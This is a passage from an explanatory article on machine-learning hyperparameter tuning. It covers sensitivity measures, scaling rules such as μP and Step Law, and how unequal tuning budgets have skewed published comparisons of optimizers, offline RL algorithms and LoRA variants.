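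The agents learned to move five simulated bodies, such as an ant and a swimmer, which Adkins and colleagues call environments. They compared plain PPO with six variants, each of which rescales one of the quantities used in training. With 200 seeds for everything, the count is

625 settings × 5 environments × 200 seeds × 7 variants = 4,375,000 runs

which matches the paper's "over 4.3 million". The whole study took about 4.5 GPU-years, or roughly 32 seconds of GPU time per run.

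Raw scores are not comparable between environments. A well-tuned agent earned about 2,300 points on one body and 33 on another. Adkins and colleagues therefore rescaled the average score p of each setting:

normalized score = (p − p₅) / (p₉₅ − p₅)

Here p₅ and p₉₅ are the 5th and 95th percentiles of all the scores in that environment. Their first measure, hyperparameter sensitivity, is then

sensitivity = (average of the best score in each environment) − (best average score of any single setting)

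The first term is what the algorithm can do with separate tuning for every environment. The second is what it can do with one setting for all of them. An example with three settings and two environments:

| Setting | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| C | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.65 |

Separate tuning picks A for the first environment and C for the second, for an average of 1.0. The best single setting is B, which averages 0.8, so the sensitivity is 0.2.

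This definition of sensitivity is narrower than the everyday one. An algorithm that fails at 624 of 625 settings would score zero if the one that works were the same in every environment, however hard it was to find. So would an algorithm that is equally bad everywhere. Adkins and colleagues therefore plot sensitivity against performance when tuned separately for each environment, and compare each variant with plain PPO on both measures.

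All three variants that normalize the advantage (an estimate of how much better an action is than the agent's usual behavior) raised both performance and sensitivity. The best average score of a single setting equals performance minus sensitivity, so it rises only if performance rises by more than sensitivity does. This happened with the most common form of advantage normalization, which rescales each small batch of data. The other two forms, both from work on DreamerV3, beat plain PPO when each environment was tuned separately, but did worse than plain PPO when all five environments had to share one setting.

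None of the six variants both improved performance and reduced sensitivity. Compressing the critic's targets lowered performance. Rescaling the agent's observations may have reduced sensitivity slightly, but the error bars are too wide to be sure. These results go against the common view that normalization helps by making an algorithm easier to tune.

Two algorithms can have the same sensitivity even if one needs a single hyperparameter retuned for each environment and the other needs dozens. The second measure, effective hyperparameter dimensionality (or effective dimension), separates these cases. To compute it, the researcher starts from the best single setting and retunes only some of the hyperparameters in each environment. The effective dimension is the smallest number of hyperparameters that must be retuned to reach 95% of the score from retuning them all. With four hyperparameters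 there are only 16 subsets to check, and the grid already contains every score needed.

For some variants, performance leveled off after three hyperparameters. For others it kept rising almost in a straight line up to all four, so there was nothing to prune. One of the DreamerV3 variants had a higher effective dimension than plain PPO. The most useful hyperparameters to retune also changed with the algorithm:

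| Algorithm | Best one to retune | Best two |
|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | Mixing parameter | Mixing parameter, action bonus |
| Both DreamerV3 forms of advantage normalization | Critic's learning rate | Critic's learning rate, mixing parameter |
| Compressed critic targets | Actor's learning rate | Mixing parameter, action bonus |

The last row shows the risk of choosing hyperparameters one by one. The actor's learning rate is the best single choice, but it isn't in the best pair, so a researcher who chose it first and then added a second hyperparameter would miss that pair.

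Both measures depend on the environments, the grid spacing and the method of rescaling scores. Adding easy environments would lower an algorithm's sensitivity, although the rescaling partly counteracts this. When Adkins and colleagues left out each environment in turn, the variants mostly kept their positions relative to plain PPO, so the result doesn't depend on any single environment. A bigger limitation is that the study measures how many of four hyperparameters need tuning, but PPO has 24 by their count, and the other 20 might matter too. They also dropped settings that made training diverge in more than 10% of runs and averaged the rest over successful runs only, so a setting that diverges in one run in twelve would give worse results in practice than its score implies.

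### What to check before fixing a hyperparameter

Fixing a hyperparameter is safe if its value is good and remains good when the others change. The second part calls for a test of interactions, and a basic one is affordable. Take a starting configuration, change hyperparameter A, change B, and then change both together. If they don't interact,

loss(both) − loss(A only) − loss(B only) + loss(neither) = 0

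apart from noise. In the five-by-five example, raising x and y from 1 to 2 gives 4 − 19 − 19 + 16 = −18, a clear sign of an interaction that the separate sweeps missed.

Suppose a researcher has swept eight hyperparameters one at a time, using 25 trials, and plans to tune three of them in a grid of 64 trials. The grid will cover three of the 28 pairs. Testing each of the other 25 pairs for an interaction takes one extra trial, because the sweep already includes the single changes. This brings the total to 114 trials. Each test checks only one combination of values. It also combines four noisy losses, which gives the result twice the standard deviation of a single loss, so detecting weak interactions would need several seeds. Still, the 25 extra trials are a small addition to the search, and they could change which hyperparameters the researcher decides to tune.

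Any claim that a hyperparameter is unimportant should state the range tested. "Weight decay had little effect between 0.01 and 0.1" is more useful to other researchers than "weight decay doesn't matter", which could be false at 3.0. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, advise checking whether the best values lie at the edge of the range, and widening it if they do. In *Mix, Don't Tune*, the lowest weight decay tried performed best on average over the other settings for all three of the larger models, so the grid can't show whether a lower value would have been better.

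A new task needs its own sensitivity analysis. Functional ANOVA works on the results from one dataset at a time, as *Hyperparameter Importance Across Datasets* (2017) notes, and Aung and colleagues found that the same hyperparameter could matter a great deal for one network and much less for another. Testing on a few similar tasks may not be enough either. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that DQN would look insensitive if tested only on three popular control problems, but across a wider set of problems, no learning rate worked well on more than half of them.

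Changing the size of a model can change which hyperparameters need tuning. In Jeha and colleagues' models with 380 million and 600 million parameters, the average loss at the worst weight decay was only about 4% higher than at the best, and weight decay hardly interacted with the learning rate. Leaving weight decay untuned would have been reasonable at those sizes. At 1.43 billion parameters, the difference in loss was 20%, and the interaction between weight decay and learning rate explained 24% of the variance.

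Finally, the trials used for the analysis are part of the tuning budget. In the example above, reporting only the final grid would give a total of 64 trials when the search used 114. Fitting a random forest to old results takes no new training, but the trials that produced those results count too, because they influenced the choice of configuration. If the researcher spent all 114 trials on a new optimizer and gave AdamW only a grid of 64, the new optimizer would get nearly twice as much tuning. Giving both the same pruned search space could also be unfair, because the hyperparameters that are safe to fix for one optimizer may be the ones that the other most needs to tune.

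## Tuning small models and carrying the settings to large ones

Even a pruned search is too expensive when every trial trains a large language model in full. If one run takes a million GPU-hours, a grid of 64 configurations takes 64 million, or $96 million to $192 million at Denain and Wu's prices. Developers therefore tune much smaller models and carry the settings over to the large one.

The cost of training is proportional to the number of weights times the amount of text, so a model with a thirty-second of the weights, trained on a thirty-second of the text, costs about a thousandth as much. A search of 200 trials on that model comes to

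200 × 1/1,000 = 0.2

of one full run, while the same search on the large model would take 200 full runs. The difficulty is that the best settings usually change with size. Researchers can correct for this with a scaling rule, or they can measure how the best values change across several small models and extrapolate. They can also start from a short list of settings that worked on other tasks.

### A rule for width

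In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) widened the hidden layers of a small image network from 256 units to 8,192. The best learning rate shifted by roughly a factor of ten, and the narrow network's best rate performed very badly on the wide one.

The usual explanation starts with a single unit, which adds up inputs from all n units in the layer before it. The starting weights are random, so their contributions partly cancel, and standard starting values keep the sum at about the same size for any n. Updates cancel much less, because the program computes them from the same kind of inputs that they will later multiply. Adam and AdamW move each weight by roughly η per step whatever the width, so one step can move the sum by about n·η. To keep that change constant, the hidden layers need a learning rate that falls as the network widens:

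η_hidden = η_base × (base width / width)

Suppose the best learning rate at width 256, η_base, is 0.008. A model of width 4,096 is sixteen times as wide, so its hidden layers use a learning rate of 0.008/16 = 0.0005. The researcher tunes η_base once, on the narrow model.

The full set of rules is called maximal update parametrization, or μP. The input layer keeps the base learning rate because its number of inputs doesn't grow with the network's width. The output layer's learning rate falls as width grows, as it does for the hidden layers, and its random starting weights are smaller than usual in wide networks. Lowering a single learning rate for the whole network would be simpler, but the word embeddings at the input would hardly learn in a very wide model.

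The fairest test in *Tensor Programs V* used a translation model with 40 million weights. Yang and colleagues compared five trials on the full model with 64 trials on a model a quarter as wide, using the same amount of computing for each search, and repeated each search 25 times. The median score was 35.33 BLEU (a measure of overlap with human translations) with transfer and 35.00 with direct tuning. The best scores were close, at 35.53 with transfer and 35.45 with direct tuning, but a quarter of the direct searches scored 33.62 or less, compared with 35.27 or less for transfer. Transfer therefore helped mainly by making bad searches rarer. When the team copied the narrow model's settings without μP, training diverged.

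They also tuned a 40-million-weight model and transferred the settings to a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion weights. The search took 7% as much compute as training the large model, which reached a validation loss of 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a rerun with GPT-3's original settings. This comparison is weaker because the rerun used lower numerical precision and, by mistake, a different kind of attention, so some of the gap may not come from tuning.

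μP doesn't cover everything. Yang and colleagues exclude dropout and weight decay, because the right amount of protection against memorising depends on the size of the dataset as well as the network. They had only experimental support for transfer across depth, batch size and training length, and the best scale for the starting weights did not carry over well to deeper networks. The small model can also be too small. They suggest a width of at least 256 and at least 5,000 training steps, among other minimums.

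Good learning rate transfer turned out to depend on weight decay. AdamW shrinks weights at a rate that depends on ηλ, so dividing η by 16 also makes the shrinkage 16 times weaker. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, trained language models with up to a billion weights on 20 billion tokens. The best learning rate transferred well only when they raised λ to keep ηλ constant. In the example above, λ would rise from 0.1 to 1.6 as the learning rate fell from 0.008 to 0.0005.

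Their measurements also undermine the usual explanation of μP. The alignment it assumes between updates and inputs holds only briefly, at the start of training. After that, the constant ηλ keeps layers of different widths changing at the same relative rate. Kosson and colleagues conclude that dividing the learning rate by the width acts mainly as extra warmup. They could largely replace this division with a specially shaped warmup, although stretching the ordinary linear warmup to half of training was not enough. The rule is still useful in practice, but a paper that mentions only μP leaves out how weight decay was treated, which can determine whether the transfer works.

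### Depth, batch size and training length

Large models usually have more layers as well as wider ones, and they train on more text in larger batches. Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues (2025), in *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration*, combined rules for all of these. In one version of their depth rule, a network with twice as many layers halves what each layer adds to the running result, and the learning rate stays the same. For batch size and data, the rule is

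η = η_base × √(batch ratio / data ratio)

where each ratio compares the large run with the small one. Training on four times as much text with the same batch size halves the learning rate, and using batches four times as large on the same text doubles it. Weight decay changes by the same factor, and β₁, β₂ and ε have rules of their own.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues tuned a model with 50 million weights on 1.6 billion tokens and carried the settings to one with 1.3 billion weights and 26 billion tokens, which takes about 420 times as much computing. The trials were small enough for them to tune separate settings for 13 kinds of component, such as the attention weights. To match the separate settings, the best shared ones needed 2.3 times as much training on the small model and 1.32 times as much on the large one. They don't know whether the drop is due to imperfect transfer or whether separate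 settings matter less at scale. Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, found that tuning components separately did worse at large scale, and their results also cast doubt on how well μP transfer scales.

There is no agreed rule for adjusting the learning rate to training length. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) uses a cube root instead of a square root, so a run 16 times as long has its learning rate divided by about 2.5 rather than 4. Mlodozeniec and colleagues cite earlier work in which the exponent ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 depending on the model's size, so neither root is likely to be right for all models. *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training* (2026) argues for carrying over an effective learning rate, which depends on both the learning rate and weight decay. That fits what Kosson and colleagues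 found for width.

### Formulas for the best learning rate and batch size

The other approach, which needs less theory, is to find the best hyperparameters at several small model sizes, fit a formula to them and use it to predict good ones for larger models. Wen and colleagues did this for the largest models in their comparison of optimizers.

In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), Porian, Wortsman and colleagues varied the learning rate, batch size and β₂ on six models with 5 million to 221 million weights. They trained each model on 20 tokens per weight, in 642 runs overall. The best learning rate and batch size followed power laws, which are straight lines on logarithmic axes. The fitted learning rate fell from 0.013 at 5 million weights to 0.0047 at 108 million, while the batch size grew from 20 passages of text to 160.

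For a model with 901 million weights, the formulas gave a learning rate of 0.0024 and a batch of 640. Porian and colleagues trained the model with this configuration and 12 others, and the predicted one had the lowest loss, 2.943. Neighbouring values differed by a factor of two, and halving the learning rate raised the loss by only 0.004. The test therefore confirms that the prediction was in the right region, but it can't locate the optimum much more precisely.

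The sweep took about 2.5 times as much computing as one training run of the 901-million-weight model. That is hard to justify for a single model of this size, though the 13 runs of the check took about five times as much computing as the sweep. In hindsight, the team could have found similar settings using only models of up to 57 million weights, with about a fifth of the computing of one large run.

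They also found that a badly chosen fixed hyperparameter can distort the formula. With β₂ fixed at 0.95, the small models did poorly with small batches, and the trend in batch size became less regular. Larger models, which use larger batches, did well at 0.95.

Tuning each model size separately also changed the study's main result, which is how fast the best model size grows with the computing budget C. With the same learning rate, batch size and β₂ for every model, the best size grew as C^0.60 on the main dataset. With tuned settings it grew as C^0.50, which agrees with DeepMind's Chinchilla study.

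A much larger effort is Step Law, from Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*. They trained 3,700 language models, using nearly a million GPU-hours on H800 chips. For a model with N weights (not counting embeddings) and D tokens of text, their formulas for the best learning rate and batch size are

η = 1.79 × N^(−0.713) × D^0.307

B = 0.58 × D^0.571

with B in tokens. A model with a billion weights and 100 billion tokens gets a learning rate of 0.0016 and batches of about 1.1 million tokens.

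Li and colleagues kept that combination of sizes out of the fit and trained 120 models there with different learning rates and batch sizes. The loss at the predicted setting was within 0.09% of the best they found. The formula from Porian and colleagues came within 0.37%, and three other formulas were off by about 0.9%. On a loss of 2.3, 0.09% is about 0.002 and 0.9% is about 0.02.

The test favors Step Law because it used the same training set-up as the fit. For example, Li and colleagues ended every run at the same very low learning rate, and they show that the more common practice of ending at a tenth of the peak lowers the best peak rate. A formula fitted under that practice would look wrong here even if it worked well in its original setting. In their more demanding tests, Step Law came within 0.25% of the best loss on other data mixtures and within 0.5% on mixture-of-experts models,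 which use only some of their weights for each token.

Romanyukov, Novikov and colleagues (2026) tested the formulas far below their original range, on models with 0.25 million to 2 million weights, in *Does Step Law Transfer to Small-Scale Language Models?* The best values still followed power laws, and the best batch size still depended on the data, not model size. But Step Law set the learning rate too high by a factor of 2.4 to 6.6, with a median of 4. The study also used simpler text and a much smaller vocabulary, so size may not be the only cause. The refitted exponent for model size N is −0.508 instead of −0.713. Over a hundredfold increase in model size, the resulting learning rates differ by a factor of 2.6, so extrapolating from a billion weights to a hundred billion could also give the wrong learning rate.

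Step Law also conflicts with the square-root rule from Mlodozeniec and colleagues. For ten times as much text, Step Law makes the batch 3.7 times as large and doubles the learning rate. For the same increases in text and batch size, the square-root rule cuts the learning rate by 39%. Each rule worked well in its own experiments. Weight decay may partly explain the disagreement, since Li and colleagues fixed it at 0.1 while Mlodozeniec and colleagues scaled it along with the learning rate. Combining the learning rate from one recipe with the weight decay from the other would be risky.

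### Short lists of ready-made settings

Scaling rules and formulas assume that someone has tuned smaller versions of the same task. When no one has, a researcher can try settings that worked on other tasks. The simplest option is to use a library's defaults, which give a single combination of hyperparameters. In *Training neural networks faster with minimal tuning using pre-computed lists of hyperparameters*, Medapati, Kasimbeg and colleagues (2025) made a list of five combinations of hyperparameters for NAdamW, a variant of AdamW with a different form of momentum.

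They drew 200 configurations from a broad search space and ran each one on eight tasks, including speech recognition, translation and image classification. Each task had a target score and a step limit. To rate a list of configurations, they took the fastest one on each task and divided the steps it needed by the steps allowed, counting a missed target as 2. The list's rating is the geometric mean of these numbers, and lower is better. With two tasks, a configuration that reaches one target in half the allowed steps and misses the other gets √(0.5 × 2) = 1, while one that reaches both in 90% of the allowed steps gets 0.9.

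The program started a list with the configuration that had the lowest loss, then repeatedly added whichever one lowered the list's loss most. Someone who can run only three trials uses the first three entries. Checking every possible set instead of adding one entry at a time gave lower losses on the tasks used for the selection, but worse results on new tasks.

To test the method fairly, Medapati and colleagues built eight lists, each from seven of the tasks, and tried each list on the task they had left out:

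| Method | Trials per task | Targets reached (of 8) |
|---|---|---|
| List built without the task | 5 | 7 |
| Learning-rate sweep, weight decay 0.5 | 5 | 2 |
| Learning-rate sweep, weight decay 0.0001 | 5 | 2 |
| Google's Vizier tuner | 5 | 2 |
| Google's Vizier tuner | 10 | 3 |
| An earlier published list | 5 | 0 |

Some sweeps missed the target narrowly, and others missed it by more. In one image task, the better sweep reached an error rate of 22.7% against a target of 22.6%, while in a speech task the result was 10.6% of words wrong against a target of 7.8%. The sweeps vary only the learning rate, so a poor choice of weight decay affects all five trials. Random search with five trials would also often miss the target, because only 2 to 24 of the 200 configurations reached it on any one task. Five random draws would therefore have between a 5% and 47% chance of including a configuration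 that reached the target.

A user of the list has to decide the length of training in advance, because the learning rate follows a schedule that ends at zero. Medapati and colleagues suggest the list as a starting point for tuning the small models in a scaling study, but they did not test it on language models with billions of weights.

### Naming the inherited budget

A paper that takes its settings from elsewhere may report few trials or none, but the five-point list took 1,600 runs to produce, and Step Law is based on thousands more. The paper inherits that tuning, which can make a comparison unequal. If AdamW's settings come from Step Law and a new optimizer gets 20 trials, AdamW has had far more tuning than its own trial count suggests.

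But a large inherited budget doesn't guarantee good settings. On a model with a million weights, the same formula could leave AdamW with a learning rate four times too high, which would give the new optimizer an advantage. A rule that suits AdamW may also fail for a different optimizer. Kosson and colleagues expect Muon and similar optimizers to behave differently as networks widen.

A check at an intermediate size can catch some of these failures. If training a model of that size takes a hundredth of the final run's compute, trying five learning rates takes 5% and shows whether the best rate matches the one predicted by the rule. The check may still miss problems that appear only at full size, like the strong interaction between learning rate and weight decay in Jeha and colleagues' 1.43-billion-weight model.

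*Block-Based Double Decoders* (2026), which compares language-model architectures, is a good example of disclosure because it shows readers what tuning each architecture received. It includes the learning-rate sweeps for each architecture on a model with half a million weights, and a two-seed check that the best rate stayed the same in wider models. It also gives the scaling rule (the base rate times 64, divided by the width) and reports that each architecture had its own weight-decay sweep.

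A paper that borrows settings should name their source, the number of trials behind them, the size of the models in those trials and any adjustment made since. Many library defaults have no such record. A paper that uses one can still name the library and version, and state that the tuning budget is unknown.

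## How unequal tuning changes which method wins

People who develop a new method usually tune it throughout development. They lower the learning rate when a run diverges and try a longer warmup when progress stalls. By the time they write the paper, they have run many more trials than the final search contains. They tend to add the baseline late, with settings from an older paper or a library. Schlotthauer and colleagues call this a familiarity advantage and suggest that it may explain the conflicting results for two optimizers, Lion and Sophia. Lion's developers reported that it beat AdamW. Sophia's developers then ranked AdamW slightly above Lion, and Sophia above both.

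Schlotthauer and colleagues tuned all three optimizers with a similar search. For each pairing of optimizer and architecture, they ran a grid of 365 configurations on a model with 50 million weights, then used μP to transfer the best one to a model with 2.7 billion. The three optimizers reached similar losses. AdamW had the lowest when the models read 60 billion tokens once, and Sophia had the lowest when they read 12 billion tokens five times. Each large model had only one run, so the small differences could be due to chance.

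Giving both methods identical settings doesn't make a comparison fair. Wen and colleagues found that the best weight decay was about 0.6 for Lion and 0.1 for AdamW, so using either value for both handicaps one of them.

### Early evidence from GANs and optimizers

Melis and colleagues showed in 2017 that a well-tuned LSTM could beat newer designs, and similar results followed in other areas. Hundreds of papers had claimed to improve on the original generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network makes images and another is trained to tell them from real ones. *Are GANs Created Equal?* (Lucic, Kurach and colleagues, 2018) compared GAN variants under controlled conditions and found that most were not significantly better than the original, according to the summary in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026).

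For optimizers, the winner can depend on which hyperparameters the search includes. Choi, Shallue and colleagues (2019), in *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning*, pointed out that some optimizers contain others as special cases. Adam, the forerunner of AdamW, takes a step of η·m / (√v + ε). If ε is much larger than √v, the step is close to

(η/ε)·m

which is SGD with momentum, at a learning rate proportional to η/ε. A search over Adam's settings that includes large values of ε should therefore do at least as well as a search over SGD with momentum, provided it runs enough trials. With ε fixed at its tiny default, SGD can win. Choi and colleagues argued that realistic searches are already long enough for the more general optimizer to do no worse.

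Teja S, Mai and colleagues (2020), in *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning*, objected that Choi and colleagues had picked the search ranges by hand for each dataset, which takes knowledge that a new user lacks. They ran random searches on nine tasks and kept each optimizer's ranges the same across them. At every budget, Adam with only its learning rate tuned was the most likely to give the best result. Tuning all four of Adam's hyperparameters did worse with few trials and was still 2 to 3% behind with many. Versions of SGD were about 20% behind with few trials and about 10% behind with many, although they won on some tasks. Teja S and colleagues also relied on prior knowledge, since they set their ranges using earlier searches on largely the same tasks and did not count those searches in the budget.

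### Wen and colleagues' three phases of tuning

Developers of new optimizers for language models have often claimed speedups of 1.4 to 2 times over AdamW, meaning that the new optimizer reaches the same loss with 50 to 71% of the text. Wen and colleagues suspected that the AdamW baselines were poorly tuned. Many of these comparisons used AdamW settings from the published recipe for GPT-3, with a learning rate of 0.0006 for a model of about 100 million weights. Changing only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast. An optimizer that trains twice as fast as AdamW with the GPT-3 settings may therefore be no faster than AdamW with a better learning rate.

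Wen and colleagues then tuned eleven optimizers, including AdamW, on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion weights. They measured the amount of training text in multiples of the Chinchilla amount, which is about 20 tokens per weight. Full searches at every size would have cost too much, so they tuned in three phases:

1. They tuned every hyperparameter by coordinate descent in six settings. These were models with 130, 300 and 520 million weights at the Chinchilla amount, and the smallest model at two, four and eight times that amount. They accepted a change only if it lowered the validation loss by more than 0.003, and stopped when no single change did.
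2. They worked out which hyperparameters needed retuning as the scale changed. For each of the six settings, they listed the configurations with a loss within 0.0064 of the best. If one value of a hyperparameter appeared on all six lists, they stopped tuning that hyperparameter. This left four to tune for AdamW (learning rate, weight decay, warmup and batch size) and only the learning rate for Muon. They tuned the remaining ones in six more settings, using the 300- and 520-million-weight models with more text.
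3. For the 1.2-billion-weight model, they predicted the best value h of each remaining hyperparameter from the number of weights N and tokens D, using the formula h = α·N^(−A)·D^(−B) + β. They fitted its four coefficients to the 12 settings from the earlier phases.

To measure speed, they fitted a curve that predicts AdamW's loss from the number of training tokens. If Muon reaches a given loss after 10 billion tokens and the curve predicts that AdamW would need 13 billion, Muon's speedup is 1.3.

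No optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as the well-tuned AdamW. The matrix-based optimizers, which include Muon and Soap, were the fastest group, and were about 1.3 times as fast as AdamW on models with up to 520 million weights. The optimizers that treat each weight separately were, on average, less than 1.2 times as fast.

At 1.2 billion weights, Muon, Soap and NAdamW were all only about 1.1 times as fast as AdamW, and the gain no longer showed up in ten standard language benchmarks. After training on the most text, AdamW averaged 67.15% on these benchmarks, Muon 66.98% and NAdamW 66.70%.

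These speedups measure savings in training text rather than time. Wen and colleagues cite earlier work in which a good implementation kept the extra time per step below 10% for optimizers like Muon. A 10% overhead would cancel a 1.1× speedup.

The cases of Soap and Sophia support the idea that weak baselines inflated the earlier claims. Soap's developers were among the few who had run a separate search for AdamW, and their claimed speedup of 1.4 times was the closest to what Wen and colleagues measured. Sophia's developers had also tuned AdamW's learning rate, but their program didn't fully shuffle the training text, which made AdamW's best learning rate much lower than usual. With proper shuffling, Sophia was not significantly faster than AdamW on models below 500 million weights. So even a well-tuned baseline can be weak if the training set-up is flawed.

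The fall in speedup to 1.1 is less certain than the 1.4 ceiling. Wen and colleagues checked their formula at 1.2 billion weights with a full phase-one search, but only for AdamW. The predicted configuration came within 0.003 of the best loss. If the formula gave Muon or Soap a slightly wrong learning rate, part of the decline would come from tuning. They also fitted curves to 16 runs and predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion weights, which is a long way to extrapolate. Kimi K2's developers chose a version of Muon for a far larger model.

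Coordinate descent also guarantees only that no single hyperparameter change would improve the result, so the search may have missed pairs of changes that help only together. Missing such a pair for AdamW would make the measured speedups too large, while missing one for Muon would make Muon's speedup too small. These errors matter most when ranking optimizers that perform similarly. On the 520-million-weight model, changing one hyperparameter from its best value could reorder Muon, Soap and Mars, a variant of AdamW that makes the gradients less noisy.

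### Why a similar study ranked the optimizers differently

Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, compared eleven optimizers at about the same time and also tuned each one separately. They trained 2,900 models in roughly 30,000 GPU-hours. On their largest model, with 720 million weights, Mars and AdEMAMix were far ahead of the rest. AdEMAMix is AdamW with a second, much slower running average of the gradients. Wen and colleagues found Muon and Soap faster than Mars but didn't test AdEMAMix, so the two studies conflict mainly over Mars.

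Wen and colleagues attribute much of the conflict to batch size. The most thoroughly tuned experiments in the other study used batches of about 16,000 and 131,000 tokens, while Wen and colleagues used batches of at least 400,000. Small batches give noisier gradients, and Mars and AdEMAMix both reduce noise, so small batches should favor them.

Small batches can't be the reason for Mars's high ranking in the results of Semenov and colleagues. Mars did poorly with 16,000 tokens per batch and rose to second place with 262,000. It was second again on the 720-million-weight model, where the batches had a million tokens. But a researcher could still make Lion look weak or strong by choosing the batch size. On the smallest model, Lion was well behind AdamW at small batch sizes and about level with it at the largest.

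The learning-rate sweeps are a more convincing explanation. At 520 million weights, Wen and colleagues generally found the best learning rates between 0.004 and 0.008. They note that the other study used 0.001 to 0.002 on its larger models, carried over from smaller ones and not retuned for some optimizers. Semenov and colleagues' sweep of five learning rates, up to 0.002, on a 124-million-weight model supports this criticism. Soap and D-Muon (a version of Muon with weight decay on all the weights) did best at 0.002, so a higher value might have been better. Mars did about equally well at all five, so a range that stops too low would hurt it less than Soap and Muon. Training all three at 0.004 and 0.008 on the 720-million-weight model would show how much of the gap this explains.

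The length of the tuning runs also mattered. Semenov and colleagues tuned each optimizer on runs near the Chinchilla length, then kept those settings for longer runs. When they retuned the 124-million-parameter model for eight times as much text, Soap and D-Muon moved closer to AdEMAMix. AdamW also did better with a β₂ of 0.999 than with the popular 0.95.

Their weight-decay experiments show how easily an optimizer can get credit for the effect of a hyperparameter setting. Lion with a weight decay of 0.5 beat AdamW with the usual 0.1 in all but the longest runs. However, AdamW also did better with 0.5 than with 0.1. Someone who had tuned weight decay only for Lion would have attributed the whole improvement to the new optimizer.

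Semenov and colleagues also found that settings inherited from a popular codebase could change the winner. Soap's developers had used a small weight decay, a learning rate that ended at a tenth of its peak, and an extra term in the loss called z-loss. On a model with 583 million weights, Semenov and colleagues raised the weight decay to 0.1, let the learning rate fall to a hundredth of its peak, and dropped the z-loss. AdamW then beat Soap, reversing the published result. Soap's developers had searched separately for AdamW's best settings, but the settings they held fixed during that search still affected the outcome.

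### JumpStart: 200 trials for every algorithm

The largest study of this problem is from offline policy learning, where an agent learns to control a robot or play a game from a fixed set of recordings, without practising. Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, tuned ten algorithms on 57 datasets of continuous control, such as moving a robotic hand. They also tuned five of the ten on 57 Atari games, where the agent chooses from a short list of moves. With 200 trials for each algorithm and dataset, a complete set would be

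(10 + 5) × 57 × 200 = 171,000 trials

and they trained 162,864 policies, the networks that choose the agent's actions. This took nearly a million GPU-hours, or about six per policy.

They scored each policy on a scale where 0 matches random behavior and 1 matches the recorded behavior it learned from. They summarized the scores across many datasets with the interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarters and averages the rest, and the optimality gap, which is the average shortfall below 1.

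To see what tuning changed, Omi and colleagues ran the original developers' code for several algorithms, with the recommended settings or those published for the most similar dataset. They compared these runs with their own tuned policies on 49 datasets. BCQ, which sticks to actions similar to the recorded ones, did better than IQL in the reference runs. After tuning, IQL was ahead on both summary measures. The tuned policies also came from different implementations, so tuning may not explain all of the change.

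Omi and colleagues compared a software library's default settings with full tuning in the same library, for six algorithms in 25 environments. The interquartile mean was 0.47 with the defaults and 0.93 with tuning. A new algorithm that scored 0.80 would look like a big advance over the baselines with default settings, but the same baselines would beat it after tuning. Omi and colleagues also derived better defaults by taking the median of each hyperparameter among the best trials in other environments. These raised the score to 0.70, closing half the gap without any tuning on the new environments.

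The old, simple baselines rose a lot in the rankings. Behavior cloning, which just imitates the recorded actions, had often ranked near the bottom in earlier comparisons. After tuning, it ranked around the middle in continuous control. On the Atari games, a version that learns only from the better recordings came first, and plain behavior cloning came second. But CQL still came last in continuous control, and its developers' own code did about as well as the tuned version.

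Omi and colleagues also used the full searches to work out how many trials are enough. In continuous control, most of the improvement in the best score came within 25 to 50 trials, but the ranking of the algorithms took longer to settle. If the leading algorithms are close, this makes sense, because a small late improvement can change their order. A researcher who stops when the scores level off may therefore have good policies but an unreliable ranking. In the Atari games, the ranking settled faster, mostly within 10 to 25 trials, while the best scores kept rising.

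Running more seeds doesn't make up for trying too few configurations. In 92% of algorithm-dataset combinations, scores varied more between configurations than between seeds. Leaving out extreme configurations reduced this to 83%. But among the best quarter of configurations, scores varied about as much between seeds as between configurations. So trying more configurations matters most early in a search, and extra seeds become just as important once the search has found several good configurations.

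Most algorithms responded mainly to one to three hyperparameters, but often to different ones on different datasets. Omi and colleagues measured this with rank correlation, which is high when the score tends to rise or fall steadily as the hyperparameter increases, and then calculated each hyperparameter's share of the total correlation. For BCQ in continuous control, the top three of 11 hyperparameters typically had 70.9% of the total. The three largest of 11 purely random correlations would have about half. Omi and colleagues instead compare the 70.9% with 27.3%, the share three would have if all 11 mattered equally, which exaggerates the concentration. Rank correlation can also miss a hyperparameter whose best value is in the middle of its range, because the score rises and then falls.

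Still, the results show that tuning only the learning rate can miss the hyperparameter that matters most. The learning rate was the most influential hyperparameter for every algorithm in the Atari games. In continuous control, the most influential was the discount factor (how much future rewards count) for BCQ and the number of hidden units for Decision Transformer.

Even with equal tuning, the winner can depend on the choice of datasets. ACT, an imitation method that predicts several actions at a time, came first across the 57 continuous-control datasets. But a different algorithm won on both measures in 24.7% of random selections of 10 datasets, and in 15.5% of selections of 20. Many published comparisons use a similar number of datasets.

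### Fine-tuning methods at their own learning rates

LoRA freezes a language model's original weights and trains a pair of thin matrices for each layer it adapts. The product of the pair acts as a correction to the layer's weights. Researchers have proposed many variants, often claiming large gains. For example, DoRA's developers reported a 37.2% improvement on commonsense tasks, and LoFT's developers reported a further 40% over DoRA.

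Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Matters*, looked at how 64 papers on LoRA variants tuned their methods. In 46 of them, all the results came from a fixed learning rate. Only one paper varied the learning rate, the batch size and the rank (the width of LoRA's thin matrices).

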